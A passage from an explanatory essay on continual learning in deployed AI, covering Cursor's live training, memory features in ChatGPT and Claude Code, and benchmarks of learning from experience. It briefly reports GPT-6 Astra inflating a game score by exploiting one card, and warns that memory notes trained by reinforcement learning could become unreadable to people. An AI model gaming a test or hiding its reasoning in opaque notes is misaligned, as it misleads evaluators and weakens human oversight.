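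These objections support the claim that no known product lets user feedback change its weights without a pause in which the developer could intervene, though for Tab that pause may be short and may not include a test. They don't support the broader claim that deployed models don't learn through their weights.

### Other systems that train on use

Cursor's method is not hard to copy. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how the developers of RLinf, an open-source training framework, rebuilt the method for Continue, an open-source coding assistant. They changed Continue to report an acceptance when the user presses Tab and a rejection when the user does something else or ten seconds pass. Because each request produces only one answer and one reaction, they used a version of policy gradient training that limits how much each update can change the model.

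RLinf didn't have enough real users for an experiment, so the developers used another language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, to score each suggestion from 0 to 10. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 3,000 examples of Python code and tested it on 1,000 others. Its average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9, slightly above that of a model from the same family with 32 billion parameters. Part of the gain may reflect what DeepSeek-V3.1 tends to score highly, since it scored the suggestions in both training and testing. The experiment shows that the training method works on a small open model, but it didn't test the method with real users. RLinf's design also includes a pause before release, when the developer runs an A/B test and deploys the new model only if users accept more of its suggestions.

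In 2026 work on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal AI agents, one group of researchers trained models on more than acceptances and rejections. They used deployment trajectories, which are records of what an agent did and how the user responded. Their method, hindsight-guided on-policy distillation, uses the user's replies, which often explain what the agent should have done. A user who writes "you should have checked the file first" provides much more information than one who clicks a thumbs-down button.

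Cursor used a related technique to train Composer 2.5. Suppose the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist. The trainers insert a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and see how it changes the probabilities the model gives to its next words. They then train the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint. With a live agent, the user's correction can serve as the hint. This is close to the third kind of feedback in the CodeBot example, where users' corrections change the system's weights.

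Companies can also buy the infrastructure for this kind of training. Prime Intellect offers a platform for agents that improve using data from real use. Dzhulgakov says that any company with its own product should train its model against that product, and that Fireworks helps many customers with reinforcement learning. Some of that work may use live traffic, but much of it probably uses simulations or saved data. The existence of a platform is also not evidence that many companies use it to train continuously.

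### Cursor since the SpaceX acquisition

Cursor's live training is the best-documented example, but there is little public evidence about it since SpaceX completed its acquisition of the company on 14 August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). In August, Cursor's product page for Composer 2.5 still advertised an improved checkpoint several times a day, but this is weak evidence that the practice was continuing, because the sentence reads like a summary of the March article. When Cursor introduced Composer 2.5 in May, it attributed the improvement to harder simulated tasks and the hints described above, and didn't mention live traffic.

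Cursor may be withdrawing Composer. In July, its *Introducing Grok 4.5* said that Composer 2.5 would stay available and that new models of its size would follow. The menu on Cursor's website listed both Grok and Composer in mid-August, but by early November its home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed only Grok. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product was renamed Grok Build at the end of November and kept Cursor's agent harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. The missing menu item doesn't prove that Cursor has withdrawn Composer, and none of this shows whether Tab still learns from its users.

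The Grok models are more informative about the premise because they are general-purpose systems from a company with the users and technical experience for live training. Grok 4.5's training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, among them records of how programmers work with agents. Users' behaviour therefore affected the weights of a general-purpose model, but through a conventional training run that ended in a named release. Grok 4.6 followed in August and matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a widely used index of model ability. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes training on model-generated data and on many kinds of reinforcement learning tasks, but does not mention live updates. For Grok 4.7, Cursor reports a new, larger base model and a longer period of reinforcement learning on tasks that take many hours.

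If live training had been an obvious next step for large general models, one would expect to see it first at SpaceXAI. The company's publicly known releases have so far been ordinary ones, though it may leave some of its methods out of its announcements. This is some evidence against treating Cursor's earlier systems as typical of the industry.

### What outsiders don't know about general-purpose models

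In mid-2026, Dwarkesh Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* still described a general model that updates every day from millions of work sessions as something to prepare for. He argues that a safety check between training and release will make little sense for such a model, and that governments should inspect companies every month or quarter instead. With Composer, Cursor could already produce more than 400 checkpoints between quarterly inspections at its fastest pace, so inspectors would have to examine its training process and automatic tests more than any particular model.

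Patel also expects live training to reward companies for releasing their best models early. A company that holds back a model for four months now loses four months of sales. If models learned mainly from use, it would also fall four months of learning behind any competitor that had released a somewhat worse model. Cursor's experience supports part of this argument, since Composer can't get live feedback until people want to use it. But live training made Composer's edits only about 2% more likely to stay in users' code, so it isn't clear that a competitor with less traffic would fall far behind.

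The public does not know how many general-purpose models already train on live reactions, or how quickly those reactions reach the weights. In September 2025, Jackson and colleagues wrote that most other providers trained on fixed datasets or paid people to label data, and released a new model every few months. They had an interest in presenting their own approach as unusual, and the statement is now more than a year old. Companies also treat the details as trade secrets, and one that trained its chatbot on users' reactions every week would have little reason to announce it. On the podcast, Dzhulgakov explained in detail how Cursor sends new weights to computers around the world, but neither guest would describe the reward that Composer learns from.

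The updates may also become less frequent as AI systems take on longer tasks. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, because most of its interactions are short. An agent that works alone for eight hours gets its feedback at the end, and on-policy training has to wait until then. Cassano says Cursor has been shortening its update cycle to make training more stable but will eventually have to lengthen it again. Feedback on these longer tasks should be clearer, since the user is judging a finished piece of work.

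General assistants already face a harder version of this problem. It may take months to find out whether advice about a job offer was good, and most users will never report back. A developer who wants to update the model every few hours has to reward something that happens sooner, such as whether the user seemed pleased with the answer.

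## The view that persistent memory counts as learning

A memory feature avoids the problem of slow feedback because it doesn't need a reward. Someone who took a chatbot's advice about a job offer and regretted it six months later can say so, and the chatbot can save that fact and use it the next time they ask about work. Although the model's weights stay the same, people who count this as continual learning argue that users deal with a system made up of the model and the text it reads, and that this system now behaves differently because of what happened earlier.

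Some academic work on continual learning now takes this broader view. Pacchiardi and colleagues include memory features among the continual learning mechanisms already in wide use. In the position paper *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) make memory central to a field that used to focus mostly on changing weights.

### How current memory features work

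All these features save text in one session and put some of it into the context window of a later one. They differ in who writes the text and when, and in how much of it the model reads.

ChatGPT has had memory since April 2024. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the first version saved facts mainly when a user gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember a trip to Singapore in July. The saved facts went out of date, so ChatGPT might suggest restaurants in Singapore after the user had flown home. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which combines information from many past chats into an account of the user. The account includes things the user mentioned only in passing, and dreaming revises it over time. After the trip, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". At first, dreaming only supplemented the list of saved facts.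 In 2026, OpenAI built a new memory system based on dreaming and cut the computing needed to serve free users to about a fifth.

ChatGPT can also draw on old chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT looks for personal context when this is likely to help, rather than searching the user's history before every answer.

Anthropic's Claude app used to summarise a user's chats once a day, and some business customers still have that version. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes the current version, in which Claude saves notes on separate topics during the chat. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, Claude has the new date at the start of the next conversation. Claude can also search old chats by retrieval-augmented generation, which finds the stored passages most relevant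 to a request and copies them into the context window. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a company that has changed its name. Once the user corrects one file, Claude uses the right name in every later conversation.

Coding agents keep their memory in ordinary files. In its manual for Claude Code, Anthropic distinguishes CLAUDE.md files, which hold standing instructions for a project, from "auto memory", the notes that Claude writes for itself. Skill files hold multi-step procedures, such as how to publish a new version of a program, and the agent loads them only when they are relevant.

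| Kind of memory | Who writes it | When the model reads it | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT memory | The model during a chat, and a background process | When it seems relevant | One user |
| Claude app topics | Claude during a chat, or the user | In later chats and some office tasks | One user, with separate notes for each project |
| CLAUDE.md | Mostly people | At the start of every session | One person, a team or a whole organisation |
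| Skill files | People or agents | When someone calls for the skill or Claude judges it relevant | Anyone whose agent has the file |
| Auto memory in Claude Code | Claude | An index at the start, details on demand | One project on one computer |

### One correction, from one session to the next

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to add a library to a JavaScript project, and it uses npm, the standard installer. The programmer's team uses a different one, pnpm, so the programmer types "always use pnpm, not npm".

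For the rest of the session, the correction works because it is in the context window. Claude also saves it for later by writing a small text file in the project's memory folder, labeling it as feedback, and adding a line to an index called MEMORY.md. The programmer sees a message that Claude has saved a memory. When the session ends, the context window is gone. Claude Code eventually deletes the old transcript too, but it keeps the memory files until the programmer or Claude removes them.

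A week later, the programmer opens a new session. Claude Code copies the start of the index into the empty context window, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first. When the programmer asks for another library, the model reads the request together with the line about pnpm, and uses pnpm. Its weights have not changed. In the notation of Pacchiardi and colleagues, the state z now contains an extra line, so p(· | z, x) gives most of its probability to a different command.

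This can fail at several points. Claude decides what is worth saving, so it might not save a vaguer remark, such as "we don't really use npm here". If the index has grown too long, the new session won't load the lines at the end. If the line in the index is vague, Claude may not open the file with the details. Even a model that has read the rule may not follow it, because Anthropic treats these notes as context and doesn't enforce them. A team that needs certainty has to use a hook, a command that runs at a fixed point whatever the model does.

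The correction also stays on one computer, so a colleague's copy of Claude Code will keep using npm until someone adds the rule to the team's shared CLAUDE.md.

### Letta's case for learning in stored text

Letta, a company that builds agents with long-term memory, has worked out the most explicit theory of this kind of learning. Letta's *Continual Learning in Token Space* (2025) treats an agent as a pair (θ, C), where θ is the model's weights and C is its context, meaning all the text that affects its behaviour. The agent meets tasks T₁ to T_N in order, and the aim is to keep its average loss low:

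L = (1/N) Σ ℓ((Cᵢ, θᵢ), Tᵢ)

Here ℓ measures how badly the agent does on a task. Traditional continual learning keeps C fixed and looks for a good sequence of weights, θ₁ to θ_N. Letta proposes looking for a good sequence of contexts, C₁ to C_N, instead. The aim is still the same as in the oldest definition of continual learning, so memory can meet even the definition that seemed to exclude it.

Changing the text has practical advantages. If an update makes the agent worse, its owner can restore yesterday's file, whereas storing a full copy of a large model's weights after every lesson would be impractical. Text can carry more information than a reward. The programmer who wanted pnpm needed only one sentence to say so, while Cursor Tab may need hundreds of reactions to learn one small lesson. Letta also points out that Tab improves for its users as a group but doesn't let an individual agent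 learn from its own experience.

Stored text can also move from one model to another. Claude has an experimental feature for importing memories from other assistants, and Claude Code can copy in another coding agent's instruction files. Dwarkesh Patel expects continual learning to make it harder to switch providers, because leaving one would be like firing an employee with months of experience. He observes that he can currently start a project with one company's coding agent and finish it with another's. If Letta is right, switching can be easy even when learning has occurred, because the user can take the lessons along.

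The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative excludes memory from continual learning partly because people can delete a stored document. Letta considers this an advantage. A system seems able to learn something even if people can later erase it, though being able to erase it is a good reason to worry less about the result.

How easily a user can inspect and delete a lesson depends on the product. Claude Code's notes are plain text files that a programmer can open and edit. ChatGPT shows users a summary, but the summary may omit some of what ChatGPT can use. The option "Don't mention this again" leaves the original source in place. To remove a fact completely, a user may have to delete it from the summary and the saved memories, delete every chat and file that contains it, and disconnect any app where it appears. In the current Claude app, deleting a chat leaves behind any notes Claude made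 from it. Deleting all of this is tedious, but an ordinary user can do it.

### Attention as a temporary change to the weights

In February 2026, the economist Samuel Hammond argued that learning from context is "(almost) all you need". His argument concerns attention, the operation that lets a language model use earlier text. For each token it reads, the model computes a key and a value, which are lists of numbers, and keeps them in temporary storage called the KV cache. To process a new token, it computes a query, compares it with all the stored keys and adds up the values, with those whose keys match best counting most. Hammond claims that the cache makes the model behave as if its weights had changed.

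A model with one weight, w, shows what he means. It predicts y = w·x, and w starts at 0. Suppose it is given one example, x = 2 and y = 6. A gradient step of size ¼ on the error ½(6 − 2w)² moves w from 0 to 3, so the model then predicts 15 for x = 5. A simplified form of attention gives the same answer without changing w. It stores the key 2 and the value ¼ × 6 = 1.5, and for the query 5 it computes 1.5 × (2 × 5) = 15. With many examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), a query q and a step size η, both methods give η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · q).

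Real attention also rescales the matches to add up to one, and real models have many layers. Hammond therefore limits the claim about a single layer to simple cases. Researchers disagree about how much of ordinary in-context learning works this way.

The cache normally disappears when the session ends, so this kind of learning doesn't last by itself. A memory file makes up for this because the model computes similar keys and values each time it reads the note. If Hammond's comparison is right, the line about pnpm makes the same temporary change at the start of every session. Hammond expects developers to eventually compile the cache into a small, permanent change to the weights, which they could test before the next session. But he thinks this may add little as long as companies release smarter models every few months.

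A commenter on *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay from early 2026, accepts that the cache resembles weights but doubts that current models can use it to learn difficult skills. A model can learn the rules of chess from text in its context window, but it can't learn to play as well as the best humans that way. The commenter doesn't think storage is the obstacle, and estimates that reading an 85-gigabyte personal memory once for each of a million tokens would cost about $10 in computing.

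The essay's author replies that Claude can learn an invented game within a conversation, and that a fresh copy would play better if the first one wrote down its mistakes and the reasons for them. This is plausible, but it doesn't address the commenter's main concern, which is skills that nobody can usefully write down. An expert's feel for a chess position may be one of them.

### Whether notes and skills are enough

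The policy analyst Dean Ball wrote in February 2026 that two new coding models, Codex 5.3 and Opus 4.6, had persuaded him that the lack of continual learning was easier to overcome than he had thought. When he gave Opus 4.6 a complex project, it searched his earlier projects for similar problems. It might find, for example, that a dataset had needed an unusual preparation step in an unrelated project two months before, and allow for this in its plan. A software engineer learns such things over weeks or months at work, so Ball struggles to see why this isn't learning on the job.

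The files the model searched came from earlier work by Ball and his agents, and the new plan would have been worse without that work. This makes the search more than the kind of lookup the model might do on the web. The model also went further than the agent in the pnpm example, because it could infer a lesson from the record that nobody had stated as a rule. Programming suits this method unusually well because a codebase is already a detailed record of past work, while a video editor's sense of what an audience likes leaves much less of a record.

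Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, bet that Opus 4.6 could learn most of a video editor's job if it kept copious notes and someone gave it as much attention over six months as they would give a new employee. In February 2026, he forecast that skills and context would be the main solution to continual learning, that they would be "plenty good enough", and that this would be clear within the year. His main reason is that companies replace their models every few months. Anyone who had trained lessons from their own work into the old weights would have to start again, as Cursor seems to have done with Composer 2.5, or stay one model behind.

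By the end of 2026, the forecast looks more accurate about what companies would build than about how well it would work. Letta lists memory management, dreaming and skill learning as central features of several coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenClaw. But in August, Patel still held that agents couldn't do whole jobs competently if they passed only text files from one session to the next. Letta concedes that models are excellent at using context but don't reliably write notes that will help with future tasks, so a long-lived agent's memory can deteriorate.

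*Prosaic Continual Learning* attributes this weakness to the difficulty of writing good memories, and predicts that models will get better at it as they become more capable. According to the paper, after each task the model should write a few short memories that it will always see, such as "This company prefers me to communicate in German", and detailed documentation that it can look up. To do this well, it has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy of itself wouldn't, and how that copy will interpret what it writes.

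The essay also estimates how long such an agent could run. Suppose its context window holds a million tokens and each task needs half of it, which leaves 500,000 tokens for memories. An agent that does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories for each would fill this space in 50 days. If it wrote only 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days. By then the company would have released a better model, which could inherit the memories, compress them and continue the work.

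Current products leave much less room. Claude Code loads 25 kilobytes of MEMORY.md at the start of a session, or roughly 6,000 tokens of English. At the essay's higher rate, six tasks would fill that. Anthropic also recommends keeping each CLAUDE.md file under 200 lines, because Claude follows longer ones less consistently. An agent can keep far more in files that it opens when needed, but it has to pick the right one to open.

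Notes are harder to use when they depend on one another. A model can apply a hundred separate preferences one at a time, but with a hundred notes about how the parts of a large program affect one another, it has to work out their combined consequences again in every session. Its reasoning may also get worse well before the context window is full. Byrnes's thought experiment about the linear algebra textbooks is an extreme case of this.

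Advocates of stored text reply that an agent can reorganise its notes between sessions, which Letta calls sleep-time compute. The agent looks for contradictions, turns particular experiences into general lessons and works out connections that it will need later. *Panini* (Rajesh, Holur et al., 2026) also favours text, stored as a structured memory, partly because further training entangles a model's knowledge with its skills. Reorganising notes should help with contradictions and repetition. It is less clear that reorganisation could give a model a concept that its weights can't represent well.

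The founders of Engram, a memory start-up, draw the opposite conclusion. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, they propose training a team's knowledge into the model's weights, so that the model knows a company the way an employee of several years does. Still, few people on either side seem to think that text will always be enough. Letta also expects agents to transfer mature memories into their weights eventually, mainly because long contexts take a lot of compute to process. An agent could do this by using its notes to generate practice conversations and training on those.

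Better notes may also be harder for people to read. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes using reinforcement learning to train models to write memories. The model finishes a task and writes notes, which a fresh copy uses to attempt another task. The reward depends on performance on both tasks, minus a penalty for long notes. The second task is usually similar to the first but sometimes unrelated, so that the model also learns when to ignore its notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* warns that this training could produce very dense text that people struggle to understand. In June 2026, Letta announced memory models trained by reinforcement learning, so the risk is no longer hypothetical. If such notes became unreadable, stored text would lose much of its safety advantage over weights.

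### Whom a lesson reaches

Most memory features help only the user who made the correction, whereas a change to shared weights can help every user. If a thousand programmers correct Claude Code about the same badly documented library, each has to do so separately, and the next programmer will see the same mistake. An assistant that learned from all thousand would be much more useful.

Shared files partly overcome this. A team can put its CLAUDE.md under version control so that one person's correction reaches everyone's agent, and an organisation can install a central file on all its computers. Shared files can spread bad habits as well as good ones, though people who review changes may catch some of the bad ones. A lesson can also reach strangers more slowly, through ordinary training and a new model release, because OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to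 improve its models unless the user has turned this off.

Keeping lessons local avoids the privacy risk of training a shared model on customers' data. It also limits the harm from any one bad lesson, but makes bad lessons harder to find for someone studying drift. A harmful note may affect a single person who never reports it, whereas a fault in shared weights shows up for many users at once.

### If the system is the learner

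If the learner is the whole system, ChatGPT became a continual learner in April 2024, when it began to save facts about its users. On this view, hundreds of millions of people now use different versions of ChatGPT, which share a model but have learned different things. A user can test this by asking the same question in an ordinary chat and in a temporary chat set to "Unpersonalized", which doesn't use existing memories. If the answers differ in a way that reflects earlier conversations, the system has learned something that the model alone has not.

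The system can also outlast the model. On Letta's account, a new release replaces one part of an agent whose memories carry on, whereas the usual account treats it as replacing one fixed model with another. A company that has used an agent to answer its phones for two years might have gone through eight models in that time, while the agent's knowledge of the company kept growing.

This view needs a limit, or almost any computer with files on it would count as a learner. A reasonable test seems to be whether the system itself turned its experience into the stored text. ChatGPT's dreaming and Claude Code's automatic notes meet this test. A CLAUDE.md file that a programmer wrote by hand doesn't, because the programmer did the learning and gave the agent instructions. Many cases fall in between, such as a rule that Claude drafts after a mistake and a person approves.

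Safety testers would also have to change what they test. Testing a model with an empty memory shows how the system behaves for a new user, but not how it behaves after someone has used it for a year. Testers could fill the memory with realistic notes and repeat their tests, though they could cover only a small sample of the possible histories.

Fixed weights still make a system with persistent memory easier to evaluate in one respect. Whatever the system has learned, its behaviour comes from a known model processing text, and an evaluator can give the same model the same text. If the system misbehaves, investigators can remove its notes one at a time until the behaviour stops. A user who chooses "Reset memory" in the Claude app deletes everything the app has remembered about them and returns to the model that evaluators tested.

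## The view that systems learn continually but poorly

One view is that live training and memory features are both early forms of continual learning, but that neither works very well. On this view, systems still lack learning that is efficient, carries over to new kinds of task and preserves earlier abilities. The fullest statement of it is a 2026 series of essays on language-model agents, which includes *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* The series counts instruction files and skill files as early continual learning, but describes current models as very weak continual learners.

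The essays' main example is AI research. Agents collectively gather research experience much faster than any one person, but when the essays appeared, no agent could do research from start to finish as well as a capable person with years of practice. People seem to learn more from each attempt. A researcher whose experiment fails may work out which assumption was wrong and what to check first next time, and after a few repetitions she checks it without thinking. An agent can write the same lesson in a file, but it may not recognise the next situation where the lesson applies.

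### Cursor as example and counterexample

The essay's account of Cursor is inconsistent. It states that weight updates "do not happen automatically in frontier systems like Claude Code and Cursor", but its later list of ways to update weights during deployment gives Cursor's five-hour training cycle for Composer as the first example.

The word "effective" does not reconcile the two passages. Just after denying that the updates happen, the writers add that they know of no system that turns records of use into good training examples and protects the model's general abilities well enough to count as effective continual learning. Composer could fail that test, but even updates that achieve little would contradict the claim that they don't happen.

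The word "automatically" offers a better defence of the denial, since Cursor tests each new version of Composer before releasing it. Cursor has also offered other companies' models, and using those in Cursor doesn't change their weights every few hours. Either point could make the denial true, but the passage includes neither, so it probably just needs correcting.

By their definition of effective learning, Composer is a weak continual learner, as the graded view should predict. It updates very often, but its published improvements are small for the amount of data it uses, and outsiders can't tell whether it has lost non-coding abilities.

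### Separating learning from ability

Saying how poorly a system learns requires a measurement, and an ordinary test score won't do, because a strong model can do well at a job without learning anything from it. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, deal with this by running each system in two ways. In one, it keeps its experience from one problem to the next. In the other, the testers reset it before every problem. The difference between the two scores is the gain. To compare different tasks, they divide the gain by the room for improvement:

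normalised gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names. It may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer with no queries earns one point, each query takes off a fifteenth of a point, and a wrong answer earns nothing. An agent that remembers where the electronics reviews are can answer later questions with fewer queries. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes formats, so the agent has to notice which of its knowledge is out of date. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 22.1 points with experience and 8.2 without. It gained 13.9 of the 31.8 points it could have gained, or 44%.

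The other five tasks are mapping radio channels, working on a codebase, analysing epidemiological studies, playing poker against opponents with fixed habits, and forecasting furniture sales. Asawa and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model and memory method on 301 problems in all. These are some of the averages across the six tasks:

| How the system keeps its experience | Model | Normalised gain | Cost of a full run |
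|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context window | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, one continuing conversation | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Whole history in the context window | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| ACE, a playbook updated after each problem | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |

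All twelve systems had a positive average gain. The 95% intervals exclude zero for the eleven with error estimates, but the true uncertainty is somewhat larger because the testers ran each version without experience only once per task. The best result, 25.4%, is relative to a maximum that is usually a perfect score. A person might not approach that score either, so the result doesn't mean that the system learned a quarter as much as a person would.

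Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history works better than dedicated memory systems. This is true of the top result, but when both used GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained as much as the plain history at about the same cost. The failures are more informative than the ranking. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) describes an agent that made its sales forecast too high, lowered it too far after feedback, and then raised it back to the original mistake instead of settling in between. Another agent had a notepad but dismissed relevant definitions because it thought they belonged to a different study.

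Claude Code is a deployed product, but these results provide little evidence about its memory feature because the agent worked through each task in one continuing conversation. The systems that kept their whole history did the same. Much of the measured learning therefore happened within a session and might not have lasted beyond it. The benchmark's first round also left out methods that change the weights, and its longest task has 120 problems, which is short compared with months in a job.

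### Repeating a fact and using it

A system can also remember new information but be unable to do much with it. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, introduces ImprintBench to test for this. Its questions cover news events, changes to open-source software and the changing histories of individual users. They are generated automatically, so researchers can refresh the test as the world changes.

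ImprintBench tests six abilities. Suppose a software library has replaced one function with another. A system shows acquisition if it can state the new name, and temporal update if it stops recommending the old one. Referential resolution means understanding an indirect description, such as "the function that replaced the old loader". Composition means combining the change with what the system already knows about programming. Implicit relevance is harder because the system has to use the new function when someone asks for help with a broken program without mentioning the change. A system shows boundary awareness if it admits ignorance of a change it has never encountered.

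The researchers found similar failures in systems that retrieve stored information and in systems that train on it. The personalisation questions are the closest to everyday memory features. A user who once mentioned being vegetarian wants dinner suggestions without meat, not just a correct answer to "Am I vegetarian?". ImprintBench therefore requires more than storage, and a system that fails it because it gives the right answer only when asked directly has still learned something since its release.

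The systems tested in *MemoryBench* (2025) also made poor use of feedback, which came from a language model playing the part of users who commented on their answers. Its authors judged that real continual learning was still a long way off, but acknowledged that simulated users may behave differently from real ones.

### When changing the weights helps

If systems use their notes badly, changing their weights might work better. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compares eight ways of updating a small open model, Qwen3-8B, as its tasks change. Two of them, ACE and GEPA, change only text. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. Four others train all the weights. The remaining two compress context into small trained components or make temporary weight changes.

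The best method depended on what had changed. In one experiment, a model had to learn to use software tools, then answer financial questions, then answer biology questions, with 500 training examples for each. GEPA, which rewrites the model's prompt, improved its financial answers by almost 40%, but nearly all of this gain was lost during the biology stage. Catastrophic forgetting can evidently affect prompts too, if each rewrite discards what the last one contained. Self-distillation, which trains the model on new examples while keeping its answers close to those of its previous version, was the only method that finished at or above its starting level in all three subjects.

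The same pull towards the past hurt performance when facts changed. The researchers compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 and tested the model on facts that had changed and facts that hadn't. With self-distillation, the model's score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, where 1 is perfect. With GEPA, it learned the most new facts, but its score on unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Reinforcement learning was the only method of training the weights that didn't raise one score while lowering the other, although its average improvement was just 1.6 percentage points.

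Reinforcement learning did badly at predicting whether a company's shares would rise in the 30 days after its annual filing, because the reward was mostly noise. The feedback a general assistant receives is probably more like that reward than like the accepted suggestions that Cursor Tab learns from.

Playbooks and fine-tuning both helped with chains of tasks in Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. On three-step chains, an ACE playbook raised a larger Qwen model's success rate from 32.4% to 46.5%, and fine-tuning on a stronger agent's work raised the small model's from zero to 40%. These experiments can't rank methods for a product such as ChatGPT, since most used one small model with its reasoning mode switched off. But they suggest that "learns poorly" is too simple, because a system can handle one kind of change well and another badly.

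*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) compares notes and weights more directly. It uses puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one grid into another. A system works through 200 puzzles based on 25 rules, each of which recurs with new grids. It receives one penalty point for each worked example it requests and each wrong answer, and 16 for failing a puzzle. The researchers then freeze the system and test it on new puzzles with the same rules, and on 100 rules it has never seen. They report how much of the penalty it avoids compared with a copy that forgets everything between puzzles.

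For the weight updates, the small model Qwen3.5-9B learned to imitate the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash. It saved 57% of the cost on familiar rules and 29% on unseen ones. In another version, the stronger model wrote notes for the small one, and both models received expert advice on what to save and how to use it. The small model then saved 34% on familiar rules and nothing measurable on unseen ones. Training had an advantage partly because the small model learned to operate its own software, which it had handled badly. But it also became better at the puzzles, solving about half of the unseen ones after training, compared with 31 out of 100 when it had worked without that software.

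This result fits Byrnes's argument that notes are a poor substitute for changes to the weights. It still falls short of a product that learns from its users, because the small model had a stronger teacher to correct it. Lenton and colleagues also tried two methods that don't need a stronger teacher, policy gradient training (the general method behind Cursor Tab) and a form of self-distillation, but neither worked.

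### Models of late 2026

Lenton and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's newer models, in three publicly available agent programs: prime-agent, hermes-agent and OpenClaw. Each puzzle began in a new conversation, so the agents could learn only by saving something. This is closer than a single long conversation to how people use memory features. Without extra advice, none of the three programs saved a measurable amount, even though they were told in their instructions that the puzzles would return.

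The reasons were mundane. Prime-agent kept a note for later sessions only if the agent marked it as global, and the agent never did. Hermes-agent loaded its saved skills each time, but they contained only general advice. OpenClaw never moved anything into its lasting memory. When the researchers told the agents to write a program for each rule, check it and reuse it, all three saved between 62% and 72% on familiar rules. Even with these instructions, GPT-6 Luna made no measurable progress on unseen rules. It could use good notes but didn't write them without being told what to write.

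Although there are signs that newer models are getting better at this, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reports roughly flat scores for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on Earthborne Rangers, an obscure and complicated card-based game. The models played it up to 30 times and could take notes, but they kept choosing similar decks of cards and repeated basic tactical mistakes.

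Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* compares a run of ten games with a run of two, counting the better of the last two games in each run. In July, models' gains from the extra practice were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more of the game's 21 objectives with ten games than with two, in one experimental setting, and other leading models achieved two or three more. Epoch AI had changed some of the test's instructions and settings between July and October, but it also found that more capable models took better notes. The agents still depended on their notes and on summaries of earlier play.

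*Prosaic Continual Learning* predicted that this would happen as models became more capable. This also makes learning harder to separate from general ability. Snorkel AI, which helped build Continual Learning Bench, wants a test on which a stronger model scores higher only if it also learns in a different way. But writing useful notes is itself an ability, so a stronger model may learn more with the same notepad.

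High scores alone don't show that practice helped. GPT-6 Astra's score in Earthborne Rangers jumped when it found a way to exploit one powerful card, which Epoch AI then banned. Astra also solves unfamiliar games with fewer actions than the human baseline, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That is fast learning within one game, but it doesn't show whether Astra would retain any of what it learned in a new session.

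An outside audit of Epoch AI's test in July concluded that the test might measure continual learning but probably didn't elicit the models' best performance. The auditors noticed that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes. They suggested forcing the agents to reorganise their notes regularly, but Epoch AI declined because it wanted to measure whether models would do this unprompted. Its results are therefore a better guide to how an agent performs when left to itself than to how one performs with a carefully designed memory system.

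### What researchers expect

The essay series also includes a survey of AI safety researchers, which it describes as fairly low-effort. The survey produced nine sets of publishable answers, with fewer for many of the questions. Five of the seven respondents to one question gave less than a 50% chance that continually learning agents would be widespread within three years, including three who gave less than 30%. Yet four of six thought it more likely than not that the first transformative AI, meaning AI able to do most of the world's full-time work, would be a continual learner.

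The comments explain some of the disagreement. One respondent gave 40% for widespread use but would have given 65% for working prototypes held back by problems such as cost or security. Another suggested continual learning might be much closer than the survey's writers imagined, because agents inside AI companies may already share a lot of information through codebases and skill files. Two complained that the survey's definition seemed to require changes to the weights, which would exclude skills that a model writes for itself, and the writers later reworded it. Since the respondents may have been picturing different systems, their forecasts are weak evidence about when any particular system will arrive.

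Better-known forecasters disagree too. In 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy expected the problems of current agents, including their lack of continual learning, to take about a decade to solve. Patel's median date for AI that learns any white-collar job as well as a person was 2032. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, gave even odds of reaching that point by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up the necessary research. In *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped to write, the leading model's weights change daily by early 2027. In March 2026, Cursor was already updating Composer more than once a day, though Composer is only a specialised coding model.

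### What score would count as existence

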